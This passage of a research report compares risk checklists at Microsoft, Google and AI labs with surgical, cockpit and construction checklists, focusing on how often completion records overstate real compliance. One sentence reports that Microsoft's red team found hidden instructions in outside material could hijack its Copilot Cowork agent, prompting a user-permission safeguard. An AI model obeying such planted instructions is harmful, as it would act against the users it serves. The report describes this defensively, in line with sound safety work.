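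The Microsoft form has five parts: the system, its intended uses, adverse impacts, data requirements, and a summary of harms with initial ideas for reducing them. For each intended use, the team lists everybody the system affects, in a table with space for ten groups, and notes the possible benefits and harms to each. The team ticks boxes to describe how mature the technology is, how complex the task is, and what people will do to oversee the system. It also describes predictable failures and possible misuse, and answers three yes-or-no questions that determine whether the system is a Sensitive Use.

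Some of Microsoft's requirements, such as those on fairness, apply only to certain kinds of system, and a team that says one of them does not apply has to explain why in writing. This discourages careless answers, because the team can't just say "no", which is the quickest answer on many forms. But "yes" commits the team to more work afterwards, so an impatient team may still prefer to write a sentence of explanation.

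In its guide to the form, Microsoft (2022) tells teams to hold at least one session for each activity and to invite colleagues with different expertise. Its worked example is an invented system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital. The team lists every use it can think of, however outlandish, and finds five. It is building the system for two of these, allocating beds and scheduling shifts. An engineer filling in the form alone might have missed the other three: insurers could refuse to pay for stays longer than the prediction, hospital staff could turn patients away if the system predicts a full ward, and somebody could hack the system to manipulate nurses' shifts. The team concludes that all five are Sensitive Uses and submits the system for review.

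The final sign-off is less demanding. At minimum, the product manager, who usually wants the product to go ahead, has to verify that the assessment is complete, though a complete form can still be wrong. Reviewers confirm that the document benefited from collaboration and different kinds of expertise, but this doesn't establish that the team listed the right harms. Individual divisions may require further approvals.

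Microsoft has since rewritten the Standard. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), it now combines core requirements, which always apply, with others for particular situations. Employees now answer "a small set of fact-based questions" about a generative AI product, and software then directs them to the relevant requirements, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). The report's chapter on how the company develops and releases AI does not mention the 2022 impact assessment by name, so it is unclear how much of the long form is still in use.

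A factual question such as "Does the system remember what users told it last week?" (an invented example) takes seconds to answer, needs no expertise in risk, and has an answer that a colleague can check. None of this is true of "Could this system harm its users?" The factual questions still rely on judgement, but the specialists who wrote the routing rules exercised it in advance, when they decided which facts indicate danger, so every team inherits their blind spots.

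Microsoft says it has added quality control to make sure assessments suit each release, but does not explain how it works. Experts gave guidance on nearly 2,500 generative AI cases between July 2025 and June 2026, or about 48 a week. Over the same period, the company handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases, or about nine a week. That is nearly a quarter of all Sensitive Use cases since 2019, so staff are at least still referring cases. More than 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% were systems built for individual customers.

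One of the agents was Copilot Cowork, which sends emails and arranges meetings on a user's behalf. It went to a Sensitive Use review because it can act by itself. None of the three published criteria (life opportunities, injury and human rights) mentions autonomy, so Microsoft must either read them broadly or have additional rules. The reviewers and Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, identified several risks, including hidden instructions in outside material that could hijack the agent. The product team added safeguards, and the agent now needs the user's permission before it sends or changes anything. This is a rare public example of a referral that was followed by specific safeguards. But Microsoft chose the example, and a competent team might have added a permission step without the review.

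The report gives no count of how many reviews stopped or changed a product, so the 450 referrals could mean that the process catches 450 serious problems a year or that specialists approve 450 products with little scrutiny.

### Google's launch checklist

*Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering (keeping large online services running), describes a launch checklist that the company had developed for more than ten years. Google counts any new code that makes a visible change for users as a launch, and it sometimes had 70 a week. In the company's early years, a few experienced engineers volunteered to advise new teams and wrote down what tended to go wrong. Within two years their list had grown long and complicated, and in 2004 Google created a small full-time team of launch coordination engineers to manage it.

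Each question on the list comes with an action. For example, if users could abuse a service, the team must limit how many requests they can send, and the list includes an existing tool for doing so. The engineer therefore does not have to decide how serious the abuse might be.

Google worked hard to keep the list short. At one point, nobody could add a question without a vice president's approval. Later, the coordinators required each question to come with evidence that it mattered, ideally from a past launch disaster, and with instructions that developers could reasonably carry out. Once or twice a year, a coordinator reviewed the whole list for obsolete items. Shared tools also helped, because a single line telling teams to use a particular system could replace a long section on building their own.

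The coordinators also separated out low-risk launches, which made up about 30% of reviews by 2008. A feature that needed no new server program and raised traffic by less than 10%, for instance, got an almost trivial checklist. Both criteria are measurable facts, unlike a product team's opinion that its feature is routine.

Google had a strong interest in a short list and a permanent team to maintain one, but the process remained a burden, and the list was still too long for the smallest projects. According to the chapter, the difficulty of launching a small new service at Google "had become a legend" by 2009, and engineers tend to sidestep procedures they find too onerous or not useful enough, especially close to a deadline.

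The checklist may also be hard to use well without training. One coordinator took 350 launches through it in three and a half years, and new recruits needed around six months to learn the job. The questions were simple, but the reasons behind them and the consequences of the answers were not. An untrained engineer can quickly answer "Do you have any single points of failure?" but may not know where to look for them. Kirsch (2017), in *Reliable Launches at Scale*, reports that Google later turned the checklist into a self-service tool, which the coordinators maintained and other teams reused. Kirsch's summary has no figures on whether the answers got worse without a coordinator's help.

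Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, a slightly shortened version of the list from about 2005, covers server failures, traffic, backups, security and spam, but not harm to society. Its subject suits a checklist unusually well, because services fail often and visibly, and staff can add a question after each failure. AI companies cannot copy this approach for catastrophes, because a list based only on past disasters would be almost empty. They would have to base their questions on near misses, tests and informed guesses.

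### How little is public about catastrophic risk

For the largest risks, companies mostly describe model tests and committee decisions. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, while risk experts centrally review applications built on the models (Google, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council that evaluates research, projects and collaborations. In its report to the OECD, Google describes evaluations that give early warning when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. None of these descriptions includes a form that staff fill in before a project reaches the council, though presumably one exists.

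Public accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic likewise focus on central bodies such as the Safety Advisory Group and the Responsible Scaling Officer, although OpenAI also has guidelines for reviewing training runs. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that both companies describe ways to automate code approval while people continue to check risky changes. This again separates routine from risky work, but for software changes rather than decisions about what to research or publish.

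None of the Meta, Microsoft and Google documents described here contains a checklist that an engineer could use to judge whether a decision might contribute to a catastrophe. AI safety was one of the areas that Meta considered automating, but neither NPR nor Protti reproduces the company's questions. Microsoft's 2022 form comes closest, but its question about injury refers to harm "to an individual". A team would have to answer "yes" both for a workplace alarm that might fail and for a model that might help somebody make a pathogen, and the answer would not distinguish one possible death from a million. Microsoft covers the most dangerous model capabilities in a separate policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, and the new Standard directs teams that build models to that framework's requirements.

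Companies may well have such checklists and keep them private. A published list of worrying experiments could give ideas to people who want to cause harm, and would show competitors what the company is working on. But a company could keep its questions secret and still publish how many checklists its staff completed, how many led to a referral, and how many referrals changed a decision. Microsoft comes closest by publishing a count of its Sensitive Use cases, but neither Microsoft nor Meta has published how many referrals changed a decision.

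## Surgical checklists: what they achieved and how often they were only ticked

Hospitals have published much of the data on their checklists that Meta and Microsoft have not published on theirs. Researchers have counted deaths and complications before and after hospitals introduced a checklist, and have compared staff's records of using it with observers' reports and video recordings. Most of this research concerns the World Health Organization (WHO) Surgical Safety Checklist, which thousands of hospitals now use.

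### The three pauses

The WHO checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud at three points in an operation. The sign-in takes place before the anaesthetic and requires at least a nurse and an anaesthesia professional. They confirm the patient's identity, the operation the patient has agreed to and its site on the body. They also check for allergies, breathing problems and the risk of heavy bleeding, and make sure the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working.

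Just before the surgeon makes the first cut, everyone in the room stops for the time-out. They introduce themselves by name and role and confirm the patient, site and procedure again. The surgeon describes the critical steps, how long the operation should take and how much blood the patient may lose. The anaesthesia staff raise any concerns about the patient, and the nurses confirm that the instruments are sterile. The team also checks that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour and that the right scans are on display.

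The sign-out comes before the patient leaves the room. A nurse confirms aloud which procedure the team performed, that every needle, sponge and instrument is accounted for, and that any tissue sample has the right label. The nurse also asks about faulty equipment. The surgeon, nurse and anaesthetist then discuss what the patient will need during recovery.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, expected the list to reduce complications by making care more consistent and improving communication. Most items are memory aids, but some need judgement, such as the one that requires the surgeon to say what might go wrong. An AI company might ask an engineer much the same question. A viewpoint in the medical journal BMJ, quoted in Physician-Patient Alliance for Health & Safety's *Safety Checklists Hold Potential But Healthcare Industry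 Needs to Reexamine Fundamentals* (2016), suggests that this mixture of checklist and briefing may help explain why studies of the surgical checklist have reached such different results.

### Outcomes in eight hospitals, Ontario and Norway

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight hospitals in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. In 2007 and 2008 they followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who had a major complication or died in hospital within 30 days fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

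The researchers also tracked six basic steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% before the checklist to 57% after it. More than four in ten patients still missed at least one step, even though each hospital had a trained data collector and a visit from the lead investigators.

The results from individual hospitals make it hard to say what caused the improvement. In one hospital, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. No patient there received all six steps, even after the checklist was introduced, because staff did not document airway checks. But the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The checklist seems to have worked there as a memory aid. In another hospital, staff already performed all six steps for 94% of patients. That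 figure did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The conversations may have helped, but the researchers could not measure that. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a study, or the drop may have been chance.

Without waiting for more evidence, Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks, and from July 2010 Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before each adopted a checklist (109,341 procedures) and three months afterwards (106,370 procedures). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change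 was statistically significant. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting a checklist, and three had significantly more.

These results are hard to reconcile with a halving of deaths, but they are consistent with a smaller benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of dying ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. If the checklist caused the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65%, it prevented about 64 deaths in three months, which would easily justify the time staff spent on it.

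Urbach and colleagues pointed out that nobody had shown a benefit in a randomised trial. Haugen and colleagues published such a trial the following year. In two Norwegian hospitals, five surgical specialties started using the WHO checklist one after another, in random order, so that the specialties still waiting served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% of 2,212 operations without the checklist to 11.5% of 2,263 operations with it. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which may have been due to chance. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, although only five groups were randomised and the staff knew whether they were using the checklist.

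### Why the studies disagree

Part of the dispute is about study design. Haynes and colleagues compared the same operating rooms at different times, so anything else that changed could explain their result. They reply that the study took less than a year, that the mix of patients stayed similar, and that the improvement did not depend on whether a data collector was in the room. But staff could still have known that their hospital was taking part, and this could have affected how they worked. Urbach and colleagues add that when thousands of hospitals introduce a checklist, many will see better results by chance, and those hospitals are more likely to publish. Their own study avoids this problem by including nearly every hospital in the province. But it is also a before-and-after comparison, and it took complications from administrative data, which are less reliable than patients' charts.

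Another possible explanation is that Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve. Their death rate before the checklist was less than half that of the eight hospitals, and about 60% of their patients went home the same day. But Urbach and colleagues found no significant benefit even for emergency patients, whose death rate went from 4.51% to 4.12%. In the earlier study, complications fell from 10.3% to 7.1% even in the four hospitals in rich countries. A low starting point therefore can't explain everything. It may explain more about deaths, because the fall in the death rate at those four hospitals, from 0.9% to 0.6%, was not statistically significant.

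Many defenders of the checklist think that Ontario's surgeons did not really use it, although the province's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations from July 2010. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote an editorial to accompany the study, and The Hospitalist published his remarks under the headline *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) report in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* that critics also objected that hospitals gave staff no formal training and that three months was too short a period. These two objections are weaker. Ontario did not require team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals ran a special intervention or educational programme, and Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods.

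In a Dutch study that Urbach and colleagues discuss, staff completed the whole checklist in only 39% of operations. Only the patients in those operations were less likely to die than patients before the checklist was introduced, and their odds of dying were 77% lower. This seems to support the critics, but an effect that large is hard to believe, and Urbach and colleagues suspect that the groups of patients differed from the start. A team rushing to save a patient's life has less time for a checklist, and that patient is more likely to die anyway.

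Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022), in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, analysed records of 8,622 operations. Urgent cases made up 45% of the operations in which staff recorded no part of the checklist, but only 18% of those in which they recorded all three parts. This difference makes it hard to isolate the checklist's effect on outcomes. An AI company that compared projects with thorough and careless checklists would face the same problem, since a team under pressure may both answer carelessly and make more mistakes.

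No observers watched the operations in Ontario, so it is only a plausible guess that staff there used the checklist poorly. But Urbach and colleagues say that the province introduced the checklist much as the WHO recommended and as many other places did. Ontario is therefore probably the more relevant example for a company deciding whether to make a checklist compulsory. An authority there required hospitals to report use, without researchers helping to introduce the checklist in each one.

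### What observers and cameras saw

Checklist use can be measured by recorded completion, the share of cases in which the checklist is marked as done, or by observed compliance, the share in which an observer or a recording shows that staff did it properly. *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, 2021) reports that recorded completion at one hospital in Adelaide, Australia, was 100%, but auditors who watched operations found observed compliance of 3.5%.

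Teams may have performed most of the checklist and still produced such a low figure, because the audit required every item to be right. If a team performs each of 19 items 90% of the time, and lapses are independent of each other, it will complete the whole list in about 14% of operations (0.9 to the power of 19). But by the same standard, the records should also have shown many incomplete checklists, and they showed none. *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres* (2017) also reports higher completion in medical records (86%) than in direct observations (27%).

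Observers of British operations also found a large gap. Pickering and colleagues (2013), in *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist*, report on 294 operations in five hospitals. Teams attempted a time-out in 257 of them (87%), but communicated all the required information in only 141 (48% of all operations). They attempted a sign-out in only 26 of the 294. Teams at one hospital attempted a time-out in 42% of operations, while those at another always did. Surgical specialty made no significant difference to how often teams tried, so the researchers suspect that hospital culture matters more.

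These comparisons show that records exaggerate how many checks staff do. In a network of nine Spanish hospitals, the records were also almost no help in telling whether a team had done a particular check. *Understanding WHO surgical checklist implementation* (Saturno, Soria-Aledo and colleagues, 2014) compared the records with direct observation of 85 operations there, using kappa, a statistic that measures how far two sets of judgements agree beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it was below 0.13 for every item on the list.

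Møller and colleagues used video instead of observers. They compared recordings of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital in 2021 with the patients' electronic records, where a nurse ticks off each of the 28 items on the local version of the checklist. On average, nurses ticked 89% of items as complete, but the video showed only 47% being completed. Nurses recorded 42 sign-outs, but the cameras captured only 36, so at least six of the recorded ones did not take place as intended. Half of the eight-item time-outs took no more than about 42 seconds.

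The published counts also show that similar totals can be misleading because they can hide disagreement about individual operations. Nurses ticked the risk of aspiration (stomach contents entering the lungs) in 31 of 45 operations, and the cameras recorded somebody mentioning it in 30. However, the two sources agreed in only 26 operations. Teams discussed the risk in 21 of the 31 operations with a tick and in 9 of the 14 without one. Chance alone would have produced agreement in about 25 operations, so kappa is about 0.03.

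Some of the gap in Copenhagen arose because the researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. Staff had checked the anaesthesia machine and the pulse oximeter, but almost always without confirming it aloud. They had also counted sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but usually too early to qualify for the sign-out. The 47% figure therefore understates how many safety checks staff performed. It better reflects how much the rest of the team heard, which matters because one aim of the checklist is to make people talk.

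*Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues, 2018) covers 136 operations that trained observers watched at the university hospital in Graz, Austria. Staff twice ticked items that nobody on the team had answered, and twice the person running the checklist both asked and answered the question. One team ticked the time-out items during the sign-in, before the time-out had begun. In another operation, somebody mentioned a mismatch in the operating site, but the team did not stop the time-out. On eight occasions, staff performed the sign-in but failed to document it. A missing tick therefore does not prove that staff skipped the check, which is another reason for the low agreement between forms and practice.

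### What teams skip most

The sign-out is the part that teams neglect most. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a systematic review, covers 13 studies of compliance. In those that measured the sign-out separately, teams completed it in 2% to 47% of operations. Pickering and colleagues think the sign-out does not fit how operating theatres normally work. In Graz, some team members left before it, and some teams did it only after closing the wound. By then the operation seems to be over, so the sign-out is an obvious candidate for redesign.

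In Colorado, more than 90% of the hospitals that answered a survey said they had introduced the checklist. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, then had operating room staff discreetly observe 854 operations in ten hospitals. Some items in their study closely match those in Copenhagen:

| Item | Copenhagen: ticked in the record | Copenhagen: said aloud on video | Colorado: observed |
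|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at the time-out | 100% | 100% | 95% or more |
| Team introductions | 96% | 7% | 30% |
| Anaesthetist's concerns | 89% | 22% | 39% |
| Expected blood loss | 69% | 4% | 19% |
| Relevant scans on display | 69% | 2% | 36% |

Teams almost always confirm the patient's identity, but they much more often skip the questions about what might go wrong in the particular operation. Many hospitals required the identity check before the checklist existed, and the consequences of operating on the wrong person are easy to imagine. One exception to the pattern comes from Copenhagen, where surgeons discussed critical steps in 69% of operations, but nobody mentioned at the time-out whether the surgical field was sterile, a simple factual check.

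Biffl and colleagues can see why a surgeon might skip some items. A team that works together every day does not need introductions, and expected blood loss may seem irrelevant to a routine hernia repair. Skipping items may be reasonable for any one operation, but the team has to decide that the operation is routine before it has heard the anaesthetist's concerns. This problem is especially relevant to AI companies, because questions about what might go wrong are a small part of a surgeon's checklist but would make up most of an engineer's.

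Even when a team goes through the items, its members may not be listening. The Colorado observers reported that physicians actively participated in only 71% of cases. They reported that most of the team did not pay attention in 9% of cases, and that the team was "just going through the motions" in 4%.

### What a completed form tells a manager

When every form is complete, the forms cannot show whether checklist use is getting better or worse. At the Adelaide hospital, Brown and colleagues replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, coached staff and changed the process in response to their comments. Observed compliance rose from 3.5% to 63%. Recorded completion was already 100% at the start, so a manager who relied on the patients' notes would have missed both the original problem and the improvement.

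Reported rates also depend on what counts as complete. In the Swiss records, staff applied each of the three parts of the checklist in 91% of operations on average, but a part counted as applied if they had completed at least one item. Counting only the parts that hospitals recorded as completely applied lowers the average to 81%, and hospitals interpreted even that category differently. Fridrich and colleagues warn that high rates can create "a false sense of safety". An AI company that reports that 91% of projects "used the risk checklist" should say whether a project counts if staff answered only one of fifteen questions.

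Completion rates can also be overstated by the time they reach senior management. *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist* covered 172 Ethiopian health facilities, which had reported to a central information system that 81% of their checklists were complete. Patients' charts showed that 61% were. Even that figure may be too high, if Ethiopian staff tick items as freely as their colleagues in Spain and Denmark. A board that receives only the summary would see neither the gap between the reports and the charts nor any gap between the charts and what happened in the operating room.

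*Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) points out that in ordinary hospital audits, the person who reports compliance with the surgical checklist is usually part of the team that performs it, and may be under pressure to report a good result. Meta's product teams are in a similar position when they verify that they have met the requirements for their own launch.

Software may make this worse. In the Spanish hospitals, electronic checklists were associated with higher recorded completion but lower observed compliance, perhaps because clicking through a screen takes less effort. Turley and Brindle discuss a newer video study of 212 blood vessel procedures in Belgium, in which teams covered fewer items with an electronic checklist than with a paper one. Team communication and engagement did not differ significantly between the two formats. Neither study assigned the formats at random, so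 the teams that used software may have differed in other ways. Still, AI companies would almost certainly use electronic forms, and they should not assume that a more convenient form will produce more honest answers.

In the calculation for an AI company above, the checklist did worse than random reviews by specialists only if more than eight in nine employees answered carelessly. In Adelaide, more than 96% of the observed operations failed the audit, although every record looked fine. The hospital figures cannot simply replace the assumed ones, because a surgical team that forgets to introduce itself may still operate safely, whereas an engineer who does not think about misuse has not evaluated the risk. But they do show that superficial use can be nearly universal in an organisation without any sign of it in the records.

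Hospitals discovered the gap between ticking items and doing them because staff are supposed to say the items aloud, and an observer can hear whether they do. An AI company could check some answers similarly, for example by testing whether a system has the request limit its team said it has. For a question such as "could somebody misuse this?", the company would have to ask a second person to assess the same projects without seeing the first person's answers, and count how often the two agree.

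## Cockpit checklists and pre-task risk cards

Airline pilots also go through their checklists aloud, so an observer can hear how well they do it. They had printed checklists by the 1940s, US regulations require pilots to follow them, and a pilot who gets a critical item wrong may die along with the passengers, so pilots are probably among the most careful users of checklists anywhere. Even so, researchers who sat behind them on ordinary flights saw many take shortcuts with the procedure, though pilots accept it.

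### Right answers without a look

On a typical airline checklist, one pilot reads out an item, such as "landing gear". The other looks at the lights and answers "down, three green", and the first pilot looks as well. The crew has usually set the controls from memory already and uses the checklist to confirm the most critical ones, so each of these gets two checks.

*Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) describes how 42 crews at a US airline used their checklists on 72 flights. Nobody had told the crews what the observers were looking for. Some pilots touched the checklist card but left it in its slot and recited the items. At night, some took the card out but did not turn on a light to read it. Others called several items at once and got the answers back together. Often a pilot gave the correct reply the moment he heard the item, without looking at the control.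 Two of six crews flying the Boeing 757 skipped the in-flight checklists for one whole flight. Both times, the captain ignored the procedure and the first officer said nothing.

Some pilots seemed to sense that their checks were poor. They hurried through all the calls and only then looked over the panel to see whether what they had said was true. This works if there is time left and nobody interrupts.

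Pilots miss errors during checklists partly through carelessness and partly because they see what they expect to see. Degani and Wiener interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines, and many said they had at some point looked at a wrongly set control and seen it in the right position. After enough flights, pilots also give the correct reply out of habit, whether or not they have checked. Before Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth, the crew had not extended the flaps, which give the wings extra lift at low speed. On the cockpit recording, one pilot calls out "flaps" and another gives the correct reply in less than a second.

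Degani and Wiener did not count how often each shortcut occurred. They published a journal version of the study, *Cockpit Checklists*, in 1993, and many airlines revised their lists in response. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, had the impression that the design of the lists had improved considerably since then. They did count what crews did with them. Berman, an airline pilot himself, sat in the cockpit on 60 flights at three airlines and noted every departure from the written procedures, however small. He recorded 899 of them, or 15 per flight. Of these, 391 were lapses in monitoring the aircraft, 314 concerned flying and operating it, and 194 concerned checklists:

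| What the pilots did | Times observed |
|---|---|
| Set the controls while reading the list, instead of beforehand | 48 |
| Answered without looking, or confirmed a wrong setting | 43 |
| Left out an item or gave an incomplete or wrongly worded answer | 42 |
| Started the list at a bad moment | 31 |
| Recited the list from memory | 17 |
| Failed to call for the list | 13 |

In the most common deviation, the pilot reads each item and then does it. This turns two checks into one, and the crew misses any step that is not on the short checklist, although the practice looks harmless and even conscientious.

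Only 18% of all the deviations were corrected, and 14% of those involving checklists. In ten of the 13 cases where a pilot failed to call for a checklist, the other pilot suggested it. But crews corrected only one of the 48 cases in which a pilot set the controls while reading. Apparently, a colleague notices much more easily that a checklist has been skipped than that it is being done superficially.

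Correction rates also differed by rank. Captains corrected 28% of the deviations made by first officers who were flying, while first officers corrected only 12% of those made by captains who were flying. First officers may notice less or be reluctant to speak up, but we can't tell which from Berman's notes.

These figures make airline crews look worse than they are, because Berman deliberately recorded trivial errors. One airline's checklists had 197 items in total, and a pilot could get each one wrong in several ways, so Dismukes and Berman estimated the error rate per opportunity at well below 1%. However, the crews had agreed to be observed and may be less careful when nobody is watching. Berman also noticed more checklist deviations on the aircraft he knew best, which suggests that he missed some on the others.

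On the 31 flights that Dismukes and Berman analysed for consequences, 89% of the deviations had no noticeable effect apart from weakening a safeguard, so a pilot who skips a check rarely learns from the outcome that it mattered.

### The Gulfstream crash at Bedford

On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and all seven people on board died. The two pilots had not released the gust lock, which holds a parked aircraft's control surfaces still so that the wind cannot damage them. They had also skipped the checklist step that required them to move the controls before take-off to see whether they were free.

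The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, recovered data from a recorder on the aircraft and reported in *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) that the pilots had not completed this check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs. AOPA, a pilots' association, reports in *Gulfstream crew attempted fatal takeoff with controls locked* that they completed the full check twice, and that they had flown together for 12 years. On the cockpit recording of the last flight, neither pilot mentions any of the five checklists due before take-off.

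The company's paperwork showed no sign of a problem. Under its manual, pilots had to complete every checklist and could be dismissed for wilfully disregarding procedures. But the chief pilot, who had to make sure that crews complied, was one of the two pilots on board. An outside auditor had passed the company in 2012, at a level that is supposed to demonstrate effective safety management. The auditor observed no flights because none were scheduled during the audit.

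The company had a risk assessment for individual flights, which covered the pilots' qualifications and experience, the operating environment and the limitations of the equipment. The NTSB found that the fatal flight would have scored low and so would not have required review. A low score would have fit the form's criteria, because the pilots were experienced and the weather was good, but those criteria don't show whether a crew does its checks.

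Gulfstream had also built in a mechanical safeguard that was supposed to keep the throttles almost closed while the gust lock was on. When investigators tested nine other aircraft of the same type, the throttle levers moved three to four times as far as the designers had intended. If the pilots thought about the safeguard at all, they were relying on it to make up for the check they skipped, but it worked so badly that the check was essential.

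The NTSB thinks the crew had probably experienced what safety researchers call procedural drift. Pilots perform a check many times and never find anything wrong, so it comes to seem pointless. They start to skip it, nothing happens, and skipping it becomes normal. At a large airline, pilots keep flying with new colleagues who expect the standard procedure, whereas two pilots who always fly together can start skipping the same checks.

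Dismukes and Berman's counts only partly fit this explanation. Pilots flying together for the first time deviated about 22 times per flight, compared with 14 for other crews, though only eight flights had such crews and the difference was only marginally significant. Perhaps strangers make more slips because they coordinate badly, while old partners silently agree on what they can leave out. An AI research team that has filled in the same checklist together for years might also start leaving things out this way.

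The Bedford crew was an extreme case, but other crews also skipped checks. After the accident, the National Business Aviation Association had experts analyse recorder data from 143,756 flights by 379 business aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Its report, *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016), found that crews did only part of the control check before 15.6% of these flights and none of it before another 2.0%. The true rates may well be higher, because only about 1% of business aircraft operators monitored their flight data, and they were presumably the more careful ones.

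The crash did little to change how often pilots completed the check. Afterwards, the share of flights with no check at all fell from 2.8% to 1.5%, but the share with incomplete checks did not change significantly. The overall rate of missing or incomplete checks was 17.66% until the NTSB published its final report and 17.58% in the three months after that, although most of these pilots had probably heard that seven people had died because a crew omitted this check. An AI company that responds to an incident by reminding staff how important the checklist is should not expect much more improvement than this.

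### How a Take 5 card works

Workers in construction, mining and energy fill in a short risk assessment before starting a job. It is often called "Take 5" because it should take about five minutes. These assessments are much closer to the risk checklist that Koessler and Schuett recommend to AI companies than cockpit checklists are, since cockpit checklists list known steps.

Pilbara Ports' *Take Five Personal Risk Assessment*, from a port operator in Western Australia, is one such card. The worker writes the task and the supervisor's name, then answers "yes" or "no" to eight statements, such as "I understand the task scope and method". If any answer is "no", the worker must stop and speak to the supervisor. The card then lists hazards, with the most critical in red. Some cards also include a risk rating. A flowchart from CQHHS (2022), a public health service in Queensland, allows maintenance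 staff to go ahead if the risk is moderate or lower, and provides a longer, task-specific analysis for higher risks.

A Take 5 card has a trigger, questions, a decision rule and a record. Like a risk checklist in an AI company, it involves everyone in judging risk.

Earlier versions of pre-task risk cards relied less on the card itself. As far as Havinga, Shire and Rae (2022) could reconstruct the history in *Should We Cut the Cards?*, one forerunner was a system that Neil George, a safety engineer, introduced in Quebec's mines. A supervisor visited each pair of miners, inspected their workplace, discussed a safety topic with them and left a completed card behind. Workers now complete the card themselves, often without talking to anyone.

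Not every authority accepts risk cards as a way of finding hazards. Havinga and colleagues cite a report on a death at a Colorado mine in 2013, which criticised the managers for relying mainly on workers' cards. Workplace inspection had to be done by "competent persons", and spreading it across all the workers did not meet that requirement. The same objection applies to decentralised evaluation in an AI company.

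### A building site with and without the cards

Havinga and colleagues studied the cards on an Australian construction project with about 80 workers. At the start, workers handed in about 100 cards a month, although a strict reading of the rules would have required more than 2,000. The researchers watched this for three months. Then the site's managers changed the rules several times:

| Phase | Average number of cards per day |
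|---|---|
| Three cards per worker per day, agreed with the workers | 101 |
| Cards optional | 9 |
| Cards banned | 0 reported |
| Cards optional again | 11 |

A researcher observed the work and talked to the crews throughout to test five ways the cards might be useful. They could help workers plan a job safely, make them more attentive while doing it, teach them about hazards, give managers data about hazards, or show that the worker and the company had taken care.

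People on the site mentioned planning more than any other benefit of the cards. But the researcher never saw anyone change a plan during or just after filling one in. Workers did change their plans at other times, such as when they went back for a different tool after looking at the site, or did something differently because of a colleague's comment.

The way workers filled in the cards helps to explain this. Many completed them before they reached the site, sometimes a whole booklet at once, and cards with future dates lay around in the canteen. One worker joked to the researcher, "Do you want to see me do one blind?" In some groups, one person filled in everybody's cards while the others started work. Workers often listed precautions they did not take and left out ones they did.

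The cards also seemed to make no difference to how attentive workers were, which the researcher measured by counting dozens of behaviours, such as testing equipment or acting as a lookout for a colleague. Experienced workers said they had learned their skills from mentors, and the card offered no new information. Workers who did not know that a job needed a special tool would confirm that they had the right tools. Managers did not search the cards for hazards either, so the data went unused.

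Many workers nevertheless supported the cards in principle. Experienced workers thought they helped novices, and people doing ordinary jobs thought they made sense for dangerous ones. But the workers who did dangerous jobs did not find them helpful. Havinga and colleagues call this the "Not for Me" effect. It should worry any AI company that surveys its staff about a checklist, because most of them might call it useful even if none of them finds it useful for their own decisions.

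The cards did help workers protect themselves against blame. During the ban, one crew filled them in before a risky and unfamiliar job, to "cover their ass". On another day of the ban, after heavy pipes fell from a crane, the site's managers told the same crew to start using the cards again for the same reason. Workers also said that people often corrected a card or wrote a new one after an accident, and sometimes rearranged the site to match. No worker described changing the site because of a card in any other situation.

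Havinga and colleagues conclude that the cards do not improve safety. That is a strong claim for a trial that covered one site and did not compare injuries. The measure of attention was also coarse. The researcher sorted each behaviour into one of five bands by how often it occurred, and the top band covered anything above 50 times. For every behaviour, each subcontractor was in the same band when the cards were banned as when they were used intensively. This could mean that the cards had no effect, or that the bands were too wide to show one. Havinga and colleagues accept that the trial was too short to measure learning, and that a redesigned card might help to train young workers.

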